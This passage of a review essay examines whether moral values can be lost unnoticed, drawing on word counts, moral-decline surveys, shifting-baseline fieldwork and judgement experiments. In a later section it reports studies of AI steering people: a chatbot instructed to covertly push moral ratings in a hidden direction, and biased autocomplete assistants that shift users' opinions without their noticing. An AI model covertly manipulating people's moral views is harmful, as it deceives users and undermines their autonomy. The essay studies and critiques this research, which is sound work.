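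Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, used a much longer list of 304 words and word stems, which they sorted into general moral terms and five moral themes. They scored each word's frequency in a given year as a percentage of its frequency in the year it was used most, so that a rare word like "righteous" counted as much as a common one like "good". They then averaged the scores in each group for every year from 1900 to 2007.

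The use of general moral terms fell steeply until about 1980, as Kesebir and Kesebir would have predicted, and then rose just as steeply. Words about purity and sanctity followed the same pattern. Words about loyalty to a group rose throughout the century. Words about harm and care declined gently until about 1960 and climbed from about 1980. Words about authority peaked in the late 1960s, when authors often wrote about rebellion and dissent. The fairness words had no common trend, so Wheeler and colleagues advise against reading much into their average. This evidence suggests that English-language authors changed which moral matters they wrote about, and that the general decline lasted only until about 1980.

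Even the fall in the virtue words depends on how one counts. Prinzing, a researcher at a university initiative that promotes character education, counted the same 50 words in American books from 1800 to 2022. He found a sharp fall during the nineteenth century, no significant change between 1900 and 1999, and a rise since 2000. His result and the earlier one may both be correct. Kesebir and Kesebir tested each word separately, whereas Prinzing modelled the raw frequencies of all 50 together, so increases in a few common words, such as "love" and "justice", could have offset declines in many rare ones.

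The rise after 2000 may not be real. Language Log's *More on trends in the Google ngrams corpus*, a post on a blog by linguists, explains that Google's collection switches abruptly at some point after 2000 from scanned library books to digital files from publishers. This altered the frequency of nearly all words. All 14 words checked in the post, which writers had cited as examples of moral or religious decline, become more common in the last years of the data. The switch came too late to explain the upturn that Wheeler and colleagues date to 1980. But they warn that the collection may contain more and more scientific books as the century goes on. Their list of loyalty words includes "group", which medical authors may use often when describing drug trials.

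Authors may also express an old idea in new words. According to an article in The New Republic, "conscience" became rarer but "eats at you" became more common, and people who would never write about virtue readily call someone a stand-up guy. Underwood (2012), in *how not to do things with words*, suggests that Kesebir and Kesebir may have overlooked newer words with moral overtones, such as "professional". A manager who calls a colleague's behaviour unprofessional often means it was unkind or dishonest.

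It is just as easy to assume wrongly that a concept has survived because its word is still common. If Anscombe was right about "ought", a count of the word would have shown nothing unusual while the idea behind it disappeared. Word counts are therefore a poor test for concept loss. They can show what published authors wrote about and when that changed, but researchers need other evidence to find out whether readers cared about honesty or were honest.

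### A moral decline that surveys do not find

Many people believe that morality is declining. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked about 220,000 Americans, between 1949 and 2019, whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 percent of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined, and they were as likely to say so in the early decades as in the later ones. Surveys of 354,000 people in 59 other countries gave a similar result.

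In their own experiments, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a seven-point scale. In one of them, the average rating was 4.9 for people in 2000, 4.8 for 2010 and 4.4 for 2020. Participants attributed the decline they perceived partly to individuals getting worse and partly to cohort replacement, with good people dying and worse people taking their place.

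To find out whether they were right, Mastroianni and Gilbert examined answers to questions about the present that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years. Pollsters had asked, for example, whether people had been treated with respect the day before, had been mugged, or had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. About 4.5 million people answered the 107 American questions between 1965 and 2020. If people had become steadily worse, the answers should have become worse too, but they hardly changed. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in the answers.

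Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the illusion arises because people hear more about strangers' bad deeds than about their good ones, and because bad memories fade faster than good ones. Suppose a man hears about ten strangers this week, three of whom behaved well and seven badly. Twenty years from now, he remembers all three good deeds but only two of the bad ones, so the past seems to him 60 percent good. That week he again hears of three good deeds and seven bad ones, so the present seems 30 percent good. He concludes that people have become worse, although they behave the same as before.

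If this explanation is right, the illusion should weaken where people hear mostly good things or remember nothing. Participants did say that people they knew personally had become better since 2005, although they thought people in general had become worse. They also thought that people had been about equally good 20 years before the participants' own birth and in the year of their birth, and had become worse only after that. Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that these results make their explanation plausible but do not prove that it is the cause.

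The figure of 0.3 percent does not by itself rule out a decline, because people in any one year differ so much from each other that even a real trend explains little of the variation. If the share answering yes to a question fell steadily from 60 to 50 percent, the year would explain only about a third of one percent of the variation. In a second analysis, Mastroianni and Gilbert classed almost all the changes as negligible. Even so, their surveys are stronger evidence against the steep decline that people describe than against a slow one, especially for questions that pollsters repeated for only a decade or two.

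Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a blog essay on the paper, summarises the argument as a choice between morality really declining and people being biased. A third possibility is that people are right about a decline in something the surveys left out. When Mastroianni and Gilbert collected questions about moral change, they excluded topics whose moral relevance had changed over time, such as men holding doors for women, or on which Americans disagreed, such as going to church. That was sensible for a study of everyday kindness and honesty, but it removes the cases in which a value might have been lost, because a topic's moral relevance changes when a society stops treating it as a moral question. A churchgoer who tells a pollster that "moral values" are getting worse may be thinking of prayer, chastity or Sunday rest, and she could be correct about those.

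Most respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same about the treatment of gay people.

### Knowing the figures and noticing the loss

People noticed religious decline in the West. When Pew reported that the decline had paused, a reporter for The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) treated it as a familiar story that American pews were "emptying steadily and inexorably". Large majorities have also reported a decline in everyday kindness for 70 years, but the repeated surveys do not support this. A widespread feeling of loss is therefore weak evidence that something has been lost. The absence of that feeling does not show that nothing has been lost either, since people who misjudge how kind strangers used to be could also miss a real decline.

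But someone can know that churchgoing has fallen without seeing it as a loss. Stolz, who knows the figures well, told Kalina Anguelova in an interview about the study that people need religion less now that they have medicine, physics and the welfare state, and that the void it leaves therefore doesn't have to be filled. He does not count the change as a loss. A priest who reads the same figures may grieve over the decline, and neither man could use the figures to prove the other wrong.

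Reckwitz's definition of loss seems too strict. It requires that a loss be experienced as one, so a statistic could never be enough to establish it. An heir who learns from old bank statements that her guardian spent her inheritance has discovered a loss, although she never had the money and never missed it. She can recognize the loss because she knows what money is good for. Someone whose parents and grandparents never prayed may know from polls what percentage of people used to pray without knowing what they got from it. He would have to learn that from people who still pray, or from what earlier generations wrote about prayer.

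## Field studies of shifting baselines

Ecologists have looked for unnoticed loss in places where they can compare people's beliefs about the past with counts of fish or birds. The idea comes from a one-page 1995 essay in which the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly criticised his own profession. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. By the time they retired, the stocks had shrunk, and their successors took the smaller stocks as normal. Each scientist could be right about the years they had worked while the profession lost sight of most of the decline.

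Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. He wanted scientists to take old anecdotes more seriously, such as one about a colleague's grandfather who fished for mackerel off Denmark in the 1920s. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, and he found them a nuisance.

### Three generations of fishers

Ten years later, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. They interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large fish had once been common or that fishing near the shore had once been good, although people who remembered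 both were still alive. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* describes a similar pattern further north, where older fishers saw a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did.

Part of this gap would exist even in a healthy sea. An old fisher has spent more days on the water, so his best catch is likely to be bigger, and he has had more time to see fishing grounds fail. But longer careers do not plausibly explain a 25-fold difference, or why so few young fishers knew about the large fish.

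A harder problem is that the old fishers may have misremembered. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that many people wrongly believe strangers used to be kinder, and people might make the same mistake about the size of fish. To rule out false memories, Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2009. Researchers first need independent evidence that the environment changed, and then have to show that people's perceptions fit this change. Suppose old villagers say that sparrows used to be everywhere, and young ones have noticed no decline. Researchers need evidence of past sparrow numbers to tell whether the young lack knowledge or the old are wrong.

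Papworth and colleagues also distinguished two ways in which people lose knowledge of the past. In generational amnesia, the young never learn what their elders saw. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change have forgotten it and believe things were always as they are now. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (2025) defends the word "amnesia", although it is an odd one for the young, who have nothing to forget, because it emphasizes that people are unaware of the loss.

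Papworth's team looked for both kinds of amnesia, in part by asking residents of an English village about local birds. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), one of the researchers warned that time can distort collective as well as individual memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

Britain has such monitoring for birds. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, used it to check what the public believed. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), they found generational amnesia, but only a few people had personal amnesia, meaning they knew how common the birds were today but remembered no change. For two of the three most threatened species, the house sparrow and the tree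 pipit, older people were more likely to know about the decline and to support conservation. This fits the view that people who don't know about a loss are less willing to reverse it, though older people may just care more about birds.

Professionals may be less prone to the problem. Jones and two of the same colleagues asked managers of British nature reserves how many birds of six species there were, how many there could be and how many to aim for. Experienced managers gave much the same answers as newer ones. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) concludes that the syndrome may threaten conservation management less than people had thought. Perhaps the managers had all read the same counts. But records only help people who look far enough back. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee used data from the previous ten years to set restoration targets for the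 Dogger Bank, a protected area of the North Sea, although historical records show vast changes there since the early nineteenth century.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviews 73 studies from 30 countries, most of them about fishers and farmers. In 55 of the 64 results with a clear direction (86 percent), older people perceived more change, or held a higher standard of what is normal, than younger people. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23 results) and weaker for climate (24 of 31). Publication bias may explain some of that difference, because researchers who study fisheries often set out to find a gap between generations and may not have reported their results when they found none.

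Most of the 73 studies gave no precise information about past conditions, so they cannot pass Papworth's test. Soga and Gaston doubt that false memories had much influence, because nearly all the places studied were deteriorating. That suggests older people were right that conditions had worsened, but they could still have exaggerated the decline. None of the studies followed the same people over time. A young fisher's low expectations might rise as he hears more about the past, and a single interview would not show this.

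### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

People can also get used to a change while they are living through it. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond used the term "creeping normalcy", now often called creeping normality, for a slow trend that people miss because yearly fluctuations obscure it and their idea of what is normal gradually shifts.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how fast people's sense of normal weather shifts. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the United States between 2014 and 2016 and compared the number mentioning the weather in each county and week with the local temperature. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but only if it had not been unusual in the same way for years. A cold week, 3°C below what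 was typical there in the 1980s, drew extra comment at first, but no longer did after about five years of similar cold. Hot and humid weather became unremarkable even faster, though this estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

To test whether people had stopped commenting on the weather because they had adapted to it, for instance by buying warmer coats, Moore and colleagues used software to score the mood of all the tweets that did not mention the weather. These tweets became more negative in extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather still made people unhappier long after they had stopped remarking on it. Similarly, relatives in the hospital corridor could be lonely without knowing that there had once been a chaplain.

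Someone who stops tweeting about cold winters may just be bored with the subject, so silence is an imperfect sign that the weather seems normal. The study also covers only average temperatures, and its researchers expect people to find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires. In a climate model with very high emissions, temperatures rise steeply throughout this century, but people who judged by the moving baseline would still find about a quarter of all years cooler than they expected.

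### A decline of 1 percent a year

People can miss a large change if they remember only the recent past. Suppose the people of a town make 100 visits a week to sick neighbours, and the number falls by 1 percent a year for 60 years, to about 55. How big the decline seems depends on what a person compares the present with.

| Comparison | Visits a week then | Visits a week now | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
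| Five years ago | 58 | 55 | 5 percent |
| Twenty years ago | 67 | 55 | 18 percent |
| Forty years ago | 82 | 55 | 33 percent |
| The written record from the first year | 100 | 55 | 45 percent |

Everyone in the table remembers accurately. The woman who looks back five years would have seen the same 5 percent fall in year 10 or year 30. If the decline continued for 300 years, the town would have about five visits a week, and a resident with a five-year baseline would still think visiting had dropped slightly. Residents who can look back 40 years have a better idea of the change, but that knowledge will be lost when they die unless they pass it on.

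### Making gradual change visible

A small yearly decline is even harder to see when the figures fluctuate. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues looked for a way to make gradual change easier to see. They showed 799 Americans 80 years of winter data for an invented town. One group saw a graph of average temperatures, and the other saw whether the local lake had frozen each year. The trend was equally strong in both kinds of graph. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5, while those who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. An experiment with data from real lakes gave a similar difference.

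A further experiment suggested one reason. Among people who saw the lake data, 73 percent thought the pattern changed abruptly at some point, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. Neither pattern did, because the researchers had generated both from a steady trend. People can put a slightly warmer winter down to ordinary variation, but when a lake that used to freeze stays ice-free for several winters, it looks like a sudden change.

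The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), recommends such graphs to improve communication "while maintaining scientific accuracy". The graphs are accurate, but they work partly by making people see a sudden change that did not occur. The participants also saw all 80 years at once, which nobody living through them could do. In the town, a yes-or-no record of whether each sick person had any visitor that week would probably alarm people more than a falling average, and it could mislead them in the same way.

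Physical evidence can reveal changes that nobody remembers. People in New Zealand regard some estuaries as healthy although young snapper are missing from them. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (2025) reconstructs where these fish used to live and finds that they have shifted from estuaries to saltier water as their old nurseries degraded. Such evidence can supplement written archives, which are themselves part of a society's memory and may have gaps. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (2026) uses both kinds of source and finds that societies, too, forget extreme events from one generation to the next.

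Young people can sometimes learn about past conditions by asking their elders. *Indigenous community-based approaches to environmental justice through citizen science* (2026) describes a project in which people who helped to monitor a river began talking to their parents and grandparents about it. One learned that there used to be many fish and that people could swim there. But Soga and Gaston note that the influence of information alone often fades quickly, and they think the most direct remedy is to restore places so that people can experience a richer environment themselves.

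### From fish to values

Another participant in the river project said that in their culture "it was forbidden to contaminate water, but now people don't respect that." This is a claim about a lost value. It is harder to check whether people once respected the rule than to test whether the river is dirtier, since the speaker could be idealising earlier generations.

A biologist can count grouper without relying on what anyone now thinks of them, but people's standard for judging a value may change along with the value itself. Suppose that in the town's first year a visit meant an hour at the bedside, and that 60 years later people count a phone call as a visit. The town's own figures might then show no decline. A researcher who kept the original definition would find the 45 percent fall, but she might miss new ways of doing the same thing, just as a list of virtue words misses "stand-up guy".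 If a phone call comforts a sick person as well as a visit does, much of the value has survived. To judge how much, the researcher has to decide what the visits were for, which she cannot learn by counting them.

The difference is clearest when people learn the truth. If a young fisher sees a photograph of his grandfather beside a boat full of grouper, he'll probably wish he had been there. He and his grandfather agree about what makes a good catch, so he recognises the loss as soon as he learns of it. A young woman who learns that her town once prosecuted people for blasphemy may be glad the prosecutions stopped. She doesn't count the change as a loss, just as Stolz doesn't count the fall in churchgoing as one.

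Part of the argument about shifting baselines does carry over to values. People who judge by recent experience will underestimate a slow change in anything that researchers can measure consistently, whether that is grouper, visits to the sick or hours spent in prayer. The field studies make this likely, though they tested beliefs about the natural environment, not about morals or religion. But underestimating a change does not make it a change for the worse. A decline in fish seems bad only because nearly everybody wants fish to be plentiful. Few people would regret a 45 percent fall in malaria mosquitoes, even if they greatly underestimated it.

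Choosing a starting point can also involve a value judgement. *Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities* (2025) points out that coral reefs have changed throughout their history, with or without human influence, so scientists who choose a baseline are partly choosing which state of a reef to regard as normal or desirable. The town's record starts at 100 visits because that was the number when somebody began to count. An epidemic that year may have made people unusually attentive to their neighbours, and a century earlier the figure might have been 40.

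### After an improvement

A baseline can also shift when things get better. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (2025) defines the syndrome to include misjudging how far nature has improved as well as how far it has declined. In Soga and Gaston's review, younger people held the higher standard in only 9 of the 64 clear results, and most of those 9 were not statistically significant. But researchers have mainly studied places in decline, so they may have had little chance to find rising baselines. Among the British reserve managers, the results suggested a rising baseline for one of the six birds.

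The same could happen with morals. A woman who went to school after teachers stopped caning children may not know how often they used to do it, and so underestimate how much gentler schools have become. If her standard of gentleness has also risen, as laboratory experiments suggest moral standards can, she may think schools are getting harsher. She may also see little point in the rule against caning, because she has never seen what it prevents.

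## Experiments on whether people notice their moral judgements changing

To study whether people notice their moral standards changing, a psychologist needs a record of their earlier judgements and a way to tell whether they are aware of the difference. Pollsters and historians seldom have both. In an experiment, the psychologist can record a person's first answer, try to change it, and ask again.

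### How much moral judgements vary on their own

People often change their answers to moral questions when nobody has tried to persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants read eight facts about each patient, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain and how much they used to drink. They made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that participants would not remember the earlier choice.

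On average, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated choice 6 to 20 percent of the time. They did so least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and more often when the facts favoured different patients.

Keswani and colleagues want to separate real changes of mind from noise, such as a careless answer from someone who is tired. Some participants used fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. One participant might begin by weighing children, life expectancy and time on the waiting list, and end up looking only at life expectancy. This may just be boredom in someone who has made 300 choices about who should get a kidney, but it might count as moral deskilling if a doctor's judgement narrowed in the same way over a career.

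If people change up to a fifth of their answers even when nobody tries to influence them, researchers who do try have to show that people changed more answers than that, or changed them in a particular direction.

### Misconduct that grows in small steps

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested whether people accept cheating more readily when it grows gradually. In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve somebody else's estimate of the money in it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the truth. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid better, but they faced a one in ten chance of a check that could cost them $5.

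The jar always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to about $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates for the last six rounds. People who had seen the estimates rise gradually approved 52 percent of them, compared with 24 percent among those who had seen the jump.

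In a later experiment, Gino and Bazerman paid 65 people for judging the estimates correctly, so nobody gained by approving a false one. The gradual group still approved 19 percent of the inflated estimates, compared with 3 percent for the other group.

Participants may have approved false estimates in good faith, without lowering any moral standard, because they thought the jar held more money than it did. When Gino and Bazerman asked another set of participants to estimate the contents themselves, the gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the other group guessed $10.23. But on average these overestimates were too small to justify approving $14.

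Gino and Bazerman also looked for signs that people were thinking about honesty. They asked 148 participants to complete 12 words, such as "CH___", which could become "cheat" or "chime". The gradual group formed an average of 0.96 words related to wrongdoing, and the other group 1.34. Gino and Bazerman concluded that people were less likely to see gradual cheating as an ethical matter.

These findings are no longer strong evidence. Bazerman took part in an attempt to replicate one representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had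 the raw data. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* opened a series of blog posts on evidence of fraud in four of Gino's other papers. She denies wrongdoing, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal*.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports a similar pattern in people's own cheating: they cheated at double the rate when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. But the study measured how much people cheated, and people can gradually start cheating while knowing what they are doing.

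### Standards that become stricter

Moral standards can also rise without people intending it. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues asked participants to act as an ethics committee and decide which research proposals to approve. Some proposals were clearly unethical, some were harmless and some were in between. When the researchers made the unethical proposals rarer, participants began to reject milder ones that they would have approved earlier.

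Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with coloured dots and with faces. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. The effect appeared even when the researchers warned participants about it or offered to pay them for staying consistent. This suggests that people either did not notice their standard changing or could not keep it fixed. But only the experiments with dots included warnings and payments, so people judging research proposals might have been more consistent if they had tried to be.

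Lyu and colleagues, who included Levari, replicated the effect from the dots experiment in 2021, but only when participants received no feedback. When the researchers told people after each answer whether they were right, the effect reversed, and people overlooked more of the rare blue dots. An ethics committee doesn't get this kind of feedback, because nobody can tell its members after each decision whether it was correct.

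If people judge conduct in the same way outside the laboratory, they may fail to notice moral progress. For example, a woman might think schools are getting harsher even though teachers have stopped caning children. The process might also work in reverse, so that people overlook mild wrongs once serious ones become common, which would be closer to value loss.

### Defending an answer one never gave

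Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a magic trick to test whether people would notice if their moral opinions had been swapped for the opposite. In 2012 they gave 160 people a paper survey on a clipboard that asked how far they agreed with various statements, some about general principles and others about moral issues in the news. Some of the statements were on a hidden strip of paper. When a participant turned the page, the strip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of those statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now seemed to have agreed that it cannot be.

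The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two reversals. Researchers call this failure to notice a switched answer "choice blindness". Just over half argued clearly, at least once, for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

Participants may have noticed the change and been too polite to object, or assumed that they had misread the question, but a later study suggests that some would have adopted the new view. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered 140 people's answers on political issues, and participants corrected only half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people whom the researchers had asked to argue for the false answer, and the team found the same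 in a second experiment with 232 people.

Choice blindness experiments show that a person can change her mind without noticing. She believes she held the new view all along and can give reasons for it. But the researchers could produce this effect only by falsifying a record of her opinion. Outside the laboratory, people more often have no record at all, and whether they misremember their past moral views as readily without a falsified record is a separate question.

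### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to try to change people's moral judgements through ordinary conversation. The results come from 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who each completed eight rounds. In each round, they read about a wrong, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated from 1 to 9 how immoral it was and how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. Then they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and rated the same event again.

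In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the event. Its instructions were to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5, without revealing which it was doing. If the rating was 5, it picked a direction at random. To make an act seem less serious, it brought up points such as the pressure the person was under or whether the damage could be repaired. To make an act seem worse, it asked about foreseeable harm or the duties of the person's role. In the other four rounds, the chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

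Forty-seven participants rated the events again about two weeks later. The table gives their average ratings of how immoral the events were. The last row covers only 26 of the 47, because the others had given no rating low enough for the chatbot to raise.

| What the chatbot did | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
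| Talked about something unrelated (the same 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing, and the shift was still there two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened over that time, but ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those just after the chat. The chatbot had little consistent influence on how much punishment participants wanted.

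Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they found the persuasive chatbot and the chatty one about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a participant might notice that the chatbot kept making excuses for the manager and still find it pleasant and convincing. It is also unclear what it means for a conversation about cats to be convincing. Anyone who rates an event, discusses it for five minutes and then rates it again can easily guess that the researchers are looking for a change. It would have been more informative to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do and whether they remembered their first rating.

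Another problem is that the chatbot always pushes ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by themselves. A woman who gives the manager an 8 may be in an unusually stern mood, and on another day she would probably give a lower rating without talking to any chatbot. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is to be expected if moral judgements are as unstable as Keswani and colleagues found.

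Teng and colleagues answer this objection by dividing the rounds with unrelated conversation in the same way, by whether participants had first rated the event above or below 5. If regression explained the results, ratings in these rounds should also have moved towards the middle. They did not change significantly over the five minutes of conversation, whereas the ratings that the chatbot was trying to change did. This is good evidence that the moral conversations caused the immediate shift.

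The answer works less well for the two weeks that followed. The high ratings from the unrelated rounds fell significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion lasted. But the fall in the unrelated ratings would have narrowed the gap between the two sets. The researchers don't report a comparison of the first and last ratings in these matched groups, which is needed to show how much of the chatbot's influence remained. For events that people first rated below 5, the two sets of ratings did not differ significantly in how they changed over the two weeks.

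The researchers' overall measure of persuasion may also exaggerate the lasting effect. If a rating falls from 8 to 7, the measure counts this as a positive change after a moral conversation but a negative change after an unrelated one. Regression of high ratings toward the mean therefore increases the apparent effect of the persuasive chatbot and reduces that of the chatbot that discussed an unrelated topic.

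Even the immediate shift may come partly from the topic itself. Someone who thinks about a manager's motives for five minutes might judge him less harshly no matter who leads the discussion. Researchers could test this with a chatbot that discusses the event without pushing in either direction.

Teng and colleagues also chose events on which people had no strong common view. In a pilot survey, the average ratings of these events were close to the middle of the scale, which left room for change both ways. People in the pilot were only moderately confident in these judgements. Someone's opinion of a rude student should be easier to change than her conviction that slavery is wrong.

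### Writing assistants with an opinion

Software that suggests how to finish a sentence can influence people who think they are only getting help with their writing, whereas people using a chatbot that argues about a manager's conduct at least know what the conversation is about. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

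Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on more than 2,500 people, using more serious topics. These included whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that few people realised it. Opinions shifted whether the researchers warned participants about the bias before they wrote, told them afterwards or said nothing.

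*Reactive Writers* (2026) looked more closely at how people write with an opinionated assistant, using interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions. The writers did not notice the assistant's influence and felt in control of what they wrote. Their confidence is understandable because a writer can delete any suggestion she dislikes. The finished text therefore seems to be her own, even if the suggestions determined which arguments she considered.

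An AI can also influence people's judgement without offering them arguments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on the whole. After answering, they saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They did so about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Their own judgements became more biased over the course of the experiment. Reading faces is not a moral task, but a nurse who sees a computer's ranking of patients every day could form a similar habit.

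Noticing an AI's influence may not make people resist it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI. The writers came across as more opinionated, competent and positive when they had used AI. They objected to many of these distortions, but they preferred the AI's version even after the researchers had pointed the distortions out. When the researchers trained models to distort less, people accepted the models' text less often.

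These writers knew how the AI had changed the opinions in their text and chose its version anyway, presumably because it read better. If people made the same choice often enough, the opinions in circulation could drift away from the ones people hold, even though each person could have explained what was happening.

More specific information might work better than a general warning. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI in writing tasks when researchers presented it as having values. But people still read the suggestions they reject, and those suggestions could affect their opinions.

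### From a shifted rating to a lost value

None of these experiments involved the loss of a value. A participant in Hong Kong whose rating fell from 7.5 to 7, for example, still thought it was wrong for a manager to promote an incompetent relative. She understood the accusation of favouritism, and the experiment did not test whether she would now favour her own relatives.

Most of these experiments could not have detected people ceasing to ask a moral question, as they did in the invented hospital, because the experiments ask participants a moral question. Five minutes spent discussing whether a teacher may hit a student is more thought than most people give the subject in a year, so a persuasive chatbot may keep people thinking about a moral question even as it changes their answer. To detect a question disappearing, researchers would have to find out whether a moral thought occurs to people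 without prompting. Gino and Bazerman tried to do this with incomplete words, but the result comes from a paper that one of the two no longer trusts.

A two-week follow-up is also too short to establish how small shifts add up over a year, let alone a generation. Suppose a chatbot lowers someone's rating by half a point every month. If half of the accumulated shift fades before each new conversation, the total will never exceed one point. If nothing fades, it will reach six points within a year. Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had conformed to others' opinions returned to their own within about three days, and they suggest that a chatbot's influence may last longer.

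A whole society would change only if most people moved in the same direction. The chatbot in Hong Kong made stern people more lenient and lenient people sterner, so if everybody used it, opinions might become more alike while the average hardly changed. A biased writing assistant with millions of users would push them all in the same direction. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told reporters that "bias explicitly built into AI interactions is a very plausible scenario", according to Scientific American.

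The influence might also reach people who never use AI. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) describe how someone who has become overconfident through long conversations with a chatbot could lower the standard of evidence for his whole family. They expect such changes to go unnoticed because each step is small, and they recommend habits such as asking the chatbot for the strongest counterargument. The paper proposes research and contains no new data. The family might just as well notice that he has changed and argue with him. Participants who spend five minutes alone with a chatbot have nobody to argue with them, so an experiment could overstate how far people drift in ordinary life.

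Experiments that track adults' ratings would also miss any loss that happens as younger generations replace older ones. To detect such a loss, researchers would have to ask parents and their grown children which matters they regard as moral questions, and compare families whose children often asked chatbots for advice with families whose children did not.

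## Studies linking automation to the decline of religion

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that automation is one reason religion has declined. In many folk religions, shamans use divination to forecast the weather, find a cure for an illness or learn the sex of an unborn child, and people can now get all of this from machines. People have always turned to God partly for practical help, and Christians still pray more when they fall ill or run short of money, but they have less reason to pray if a machine can solve the problem.

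The same argument would apply to electricity and vaccines, yet religion survived the industrial revolution. Jackson and colleagues think robots and AI differ from earlier technology because people credit them with almost supernatural abilities. In a supporting study, a day-long seminar on AI led 76 business executives to believe that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature. Someone who believes this might feel less need for a God who can do the same.

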